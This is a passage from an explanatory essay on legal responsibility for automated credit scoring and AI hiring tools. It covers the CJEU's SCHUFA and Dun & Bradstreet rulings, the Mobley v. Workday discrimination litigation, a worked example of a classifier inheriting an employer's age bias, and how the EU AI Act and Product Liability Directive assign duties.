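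According to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*, whether a score has the necessary effect depends mainly on how lenders use it. If SCHUFA sends the same score to a bank that refuses everybody below a certain score and to another that treats it as a minor consideration, SCHUFA has made a decision about the customer only in the first case. An agency therefore cannot know its own legal duties without knowing how lenders use its scores. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to establish whether the score had played a determining role in OQ's case and whether German law validly authorised it. The Wiesbaden judges seriously doubted the second point, because the German statute regulated the use of such scores but not their production.

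### What the maker of a score has to explain

A later case concerned how much an agency must explain once it counts as the decision-maker. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract for 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Yet the information the agency then gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good.

According to the CJEU's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough, because an algorithm is not an intelligible explanation. It may be appropriate to tell her how much different data would have changed the result. If the agency thinks some of the information is a trade secret, the agency must give that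 information to a regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

Such an explanation covers only the agency's part. Dun & Bradstreet might tell a customer that her score would have been 70 instead of 55 if she had lived at the same address for five years. But this wouldn't explain why the phone company required a score of 60 for a contract worth so little. The required score depends on how the company weighs an unpaid bill against a lost customer. The agency may know little about that, just as the company knows little about the agency's calculations. To understand the refusal fully, she would need an explanation from both.

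### A software vendor as the employer's agent

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's recruitment software, and that all of them rejected him. One of the jobs closely matched work he was already doing for the same company as a contractor. He applied for another at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. In February 2023 he sued Workday in a federal court in California.

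The court has not decided whether Workday's tools discriminate, and Workday denies that they do. At the first stage, Judge Rita Lin had to accept Mobley's factual allegations as true and decide whether they would give him a legal claim. She dismissed his original complaint in January 2024 but allowed him to amend it.

In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Workday argued that, as a software vendor, it was not covered by laws that apply to employers and employment agencies. But three of the federal statutes Mobley relied on define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Judge Lin held that a company can be liable as an agent if employers delegate to it a function they traditionally perform themselves, such as rejecting applicants. She found it plausible, on Mobley's account, that Workday's customers had done this.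 She rejected his alternative argument that Workday was an employment agency, because such agencies find workers for employers, and Mobley had found the jobs himself.

Lin used the example of a spreadsheet to explain which vendors are not agents. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet and filters out everyone over 40, the company that made the spreadsheet program isn't the employer's agent, because its product plays no part in deciding whom to hire. The same is true of an email provider whose service delivers the rejections. By contrast, Workday's tools, as Mobley describes them, recommend some applicants and reject others.

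Lin saw no reason to treat software differently from a person who does the same job. In an earlier case, a court held an outside firm liable as the employer's agent after it calculated pensions from mortality tables that led to higher payments for men than for women. Lin wrote that, under Workday's argument, the firm could have escaped liability by selling the employer a program that did the same calculation.

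She also asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that knowingly sells employers a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers don't know the tool does this. The lawyer accepted that they would be liable for intentional discrimination only if they knew. Lin concluded that, without agent liability, apparently nobody would be liable for it in the hypothetical.

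This gap is different from the one Matthias described, because the vendor knows exactly what its product does and deserves blame, but there would be no legal means of holding it liable. The hypothetical vendor is also much worse than Workday is alleged to be. In the same ruling, Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination because he hadn't alleged that Workday intended employers to use its tools to discriminate. His remaining claims were for disparate impact, which means that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it to.

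### Workday's AI and the employer's criteria

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), which Lin issued in May, provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action that other applicants can join. It is open to people aged 40 and over who have applied for jobs through Workday since 24 September 2020, if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application and the result was not a recommendation to hire. The employer must also have received that result, unless Workday's system rejected the applicant automatically.

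One of the disputed tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in a job posting with those in an application and rates the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday argued that it doesn't recommend or screen out anyone, and that employers can switch its AI features off or ignore them. Lin replied that software can participate in a decision even if it can't reject people by itself. An applicant rated "low" could therefore count as denied a recommendation. She told the parties to discuss which other ratings should count.

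Lin excluded applicants who were screened only on criteria that the employer alone had selected, even if Workday's software applied those criteria. In that case, Workday would be no different from the maker of a spreadsheet. Workday can argue at a later stage that the employers' preferences caused any disparity and that its algorithms merely carried out those preferences.

How strongly the user relies on a score matters less to the American court than to the CJEU. Lin allowed the collective regardless of how much weight each employer gave the recommendations, because the alleged harm is having to compete on unequal terms. If an employer ignored a low rating, the applicant could still belong to the collective, though she might not be entitled to damages. In Europe, a score that a lender ignored would hardly have played a determining role.

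Candidate Skills Match might also count as making decisions under Article 22 if recruiters almost always rejected applicants with low ratings. If recruiters regularly read low-rated applications and interviewed some of the applicants, the CJEU's reasoning would give applicants much less protection.

### The case in 2026

The case has grown since the 2024 ruling. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the court decided in July 2025 that the collective also included applicants screened by the AI features of HiredScore, another company's product that Workday had acquired. Workday had argued that HiredScore was a separate product with different algorithms, but Lin put off ruling on that argument.

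In March 2026 Lin rejected Workday's argument that the federal age discrimination law doesn't allow disparate impact claims by job applicants. HR Dive reports that Workday had relied on Congress's failed attempts to amend the law to cover them. The ruling matters to everyone in the age collective, although Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, thinks commentators made too much of it and sums it up as "not much, carry on". A higher court could still disagree with Lin, but according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Lin's court refused in July to let Workday appeal the order immediately.

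On 22 June Lin allowed claims under California's discrimination law to proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Workday argued its liability as an agent should depend on whether its customers were liable. Lin instead applied a California Supreme Court decision that makes an agent directly liable for its own part in the regulated activity. A vendor could therefore be liable even if the employer was not, which the hypothetical about historically Black colleges seems to require.

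Lin also declined to dismiss a claim that the software can screen out people with disabilities by using signs of illness, such as medical leave. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) quotes Workday's reply that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits". The claim and the reply could both be true, since a classifier can disadvantage a group without taking group membership as an input, as the health-care score did.

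The applicants may have difficulty proving a disparity. *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) describes two disputes about evidence. In May the court refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, and in July it confirmed that Workday doesn't possess this data in the legal sense. The data is on Workday's servers, but in password-protected customer accounts that Workday's contracts forbid it to access freely. The court also held that Workday can keep its bias tests of Candidate Skills Match confidential, because its lawyers selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Strydom advises employers not to rely on a vendor's tests to defend their own decisions.

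In September 2026 the news outlet Columbus' BIN 1230 reported, in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*, that the applicants have asked to sue as a class. Strydom gives the hearing date as 9 March 2027. According to *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), Workday opposed the request on 10 November and asked the court to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday calls itself a vendor that "made none of the decisions they challenge". It also says that two companies built the three disputed features using different data, and that each customer chooses whether to switch them on and how to configure them.

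### A tool that learns from an employer's past choices

Lin's distinction between Workday's AI and the employer's criteria is easy to apply when one party clearly supplied the rule. It seems to assume that we can tell the employer's preferences apart from the vendor's contribution, which is harder when a tool infers those preferences from the employer's behaviour.

| How the tool screens applicants | Where the rule comes from | Treatment under the 2025 order |
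|---|---|---|
| Filters out everyone above an age the employer enters | The employer's explicit instruction | The employer's own screening |
| Compares applicants' skills with a job posting | The employer's list of skills and the vendor's way of matching them | The vendor's AI |
| Learns from whom the employer has rejected | The employer's past choices and the vendor's training method | The vendor's AI, but the source of any disparity is left for later |

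Mobley alleges that a feature called Workday Assessment Connector works in the third way, recommending members of a protected group less often if it detects that an employer disfavours them. Workday says that the feature only connects employers to other companies' AI tools. Either way, a tool that did what Mobley alleges would be easy to build, because an employer's records of past applications are convenient training data.

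Suppose an employer used to interview 30 per cent of qualified applicants under 40 and 15 per cent of equally qualified older ones. A vendor trains a classifier to predict whom this employer would interview. The classifier's input data doesn't include age, but it does include graduation years, from which the classifier can infer age. If its scores are calibrated, the younger applicants score 0.30 and the older ones 0.15. With a threshold of 0.20, the tool recommends all of the younger applicants and none of the older ones.

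The employer's past choices explain why the older applicants have lower scores, but its recruiters never rejected all of them. The threshold turned a lower chance of an interview into no chance. If the vendor chose the threshold, it can't say that the tool merely copied the employer. If the employer chose it, perhaps to limit the number of interviews, it may not have foreseen this effect.

There would be no disparity if the employer had treated both groups alike in the past, or if the vendor had trained the tool on something unrelated to age. The employer's past treatment and the vendor's training choice were therefore both necessary for the disparity, so each would have a degree of responsibility of 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure.

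A human recruitment consultant who noticed that a client disliked older applicants, and stopped recommending them, could hardly argue in defence that the preference was the client's. The consultant would have worked out what the client wanted and acted on it, which is more than applying criteria the client had set. Lin held that the law does not distinguish between delegating a function to a person and delegating it to software. If so, under the line she drew, the vendor should be responsible for a tool that infers an employer's prejudice.

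This argument supports a finding of disparate impact better than it supports blame. The consultant knows about the client's prejudice, but a vendor whose software trains itself inside a customer's private account may never see the data. A court could find that the tool had an unlawful effect without finding that anyone at the vendor knew about it.

The tool may not reflect the employer's preferences either. The employer may have a policy against age discrimination that some of its recruiters ignored. A classifier trained on their decisions would follow as-if utilities that management had explicitly rejected. Management might not know this, because it would see a ranked list of applicants and not the pattern the tool had learned.

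Pooling data would make it even harder to say whose preferences these are. If a vendor trained a single model on the records of a thousand employers, a new customer that had always treated older applicants fairly would receive recommendations based partly on other firms' prejudices. Neither the customer nor the vendor would have held those prejudices, and the firms that did would have no part in the new decision. An advantage of agent liability here is that a court needn't decide whose preference it was, only whether the employer delegated part of its hiring to the vendor's tool and whether the tool had an unlawful effect.

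### Providers and deployers in European law

The European Union's AI Act assigns duties in advance, so they don't depend on a court deciding who acted for whom. Under the Act, a developer that puts a system on the market is a provider, and an organisation that uses one is a deployer. Tools that filter job applications or assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, but there is an exception for detecting financial fraud, which would cover Elkan's classifier for card payments.

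| | Provider of a high-risk system | Deployer of a high-risk system |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | manage risks, examine training data for bias, test accuracy, write instructions | assign competent people to oversee the system |
| During use | monitor performance and correct faults | follow the instructions, keep records and check that any input data it controls is suitable |
| Towards the people affected | design the system so that humans can oversee it | tell them about the system and explain its role in decisions about them |

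These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

Providers and deployers can be hard to tell apart. Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026) note in *Transparency as Answerability* that organisations adapt systems after delivery, and that some both develop and use them. Under the Act, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. An employer that only adjusts a threshold within the limits the provider planned for probably hasn't made a substantial modification, but one that retrains the classifier on its own records may have.

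Brännström and colleagues studied a recruitment tool that a municipality was considering. They argue that a question such as "Why was the candidate rejected?" is about the whole process, including the acceptance criteria and the competition, and not just the algorithm. Checking the provider's product and the deployer's procedures separately can therefore leave the question unanswered. With the hypothetical employer's tool, for example, the provider could show that the scores accurately predict interviews, and the employer could show that it follows the instructions, even if the tool rejected every older applicant.

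Credit scores fit awkwardly into the AI Act's two roles, provider and deployer. A bank that buys a score from an agency receives only a number, so it might not count as using the agency's system under the Act. The agency could then be both provider and deployer, while the bank makes the final decision. The SCHUFA ruling remains useful here because Article 22 of the GDPR applies to whoever makes an automated decision, whatever their role under the Act.

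The AI Act's duties and the right to an explanation don't compensate people harmed by an error. The revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly treats software as a product. If defective software injures someone, damages their property or destroys their private data, the manufacturer is liable even if it wasn't careless. The injured person normally has to prove the defect and that it caused the harm, but a court can presume either one if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claim is likely to be right.

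Under the directive, a patient injured because a defective classifier missed her illness could claim from the manufacturer without showing what its programmers knew. If the classifier worked properly but the hospital had chosen an unreasonable threshold, she would usually have to rely on national law and show that the hospital was at fault. The directive would do little for OQ or Mobley, because it does not cover financial loss or discrimination alone.
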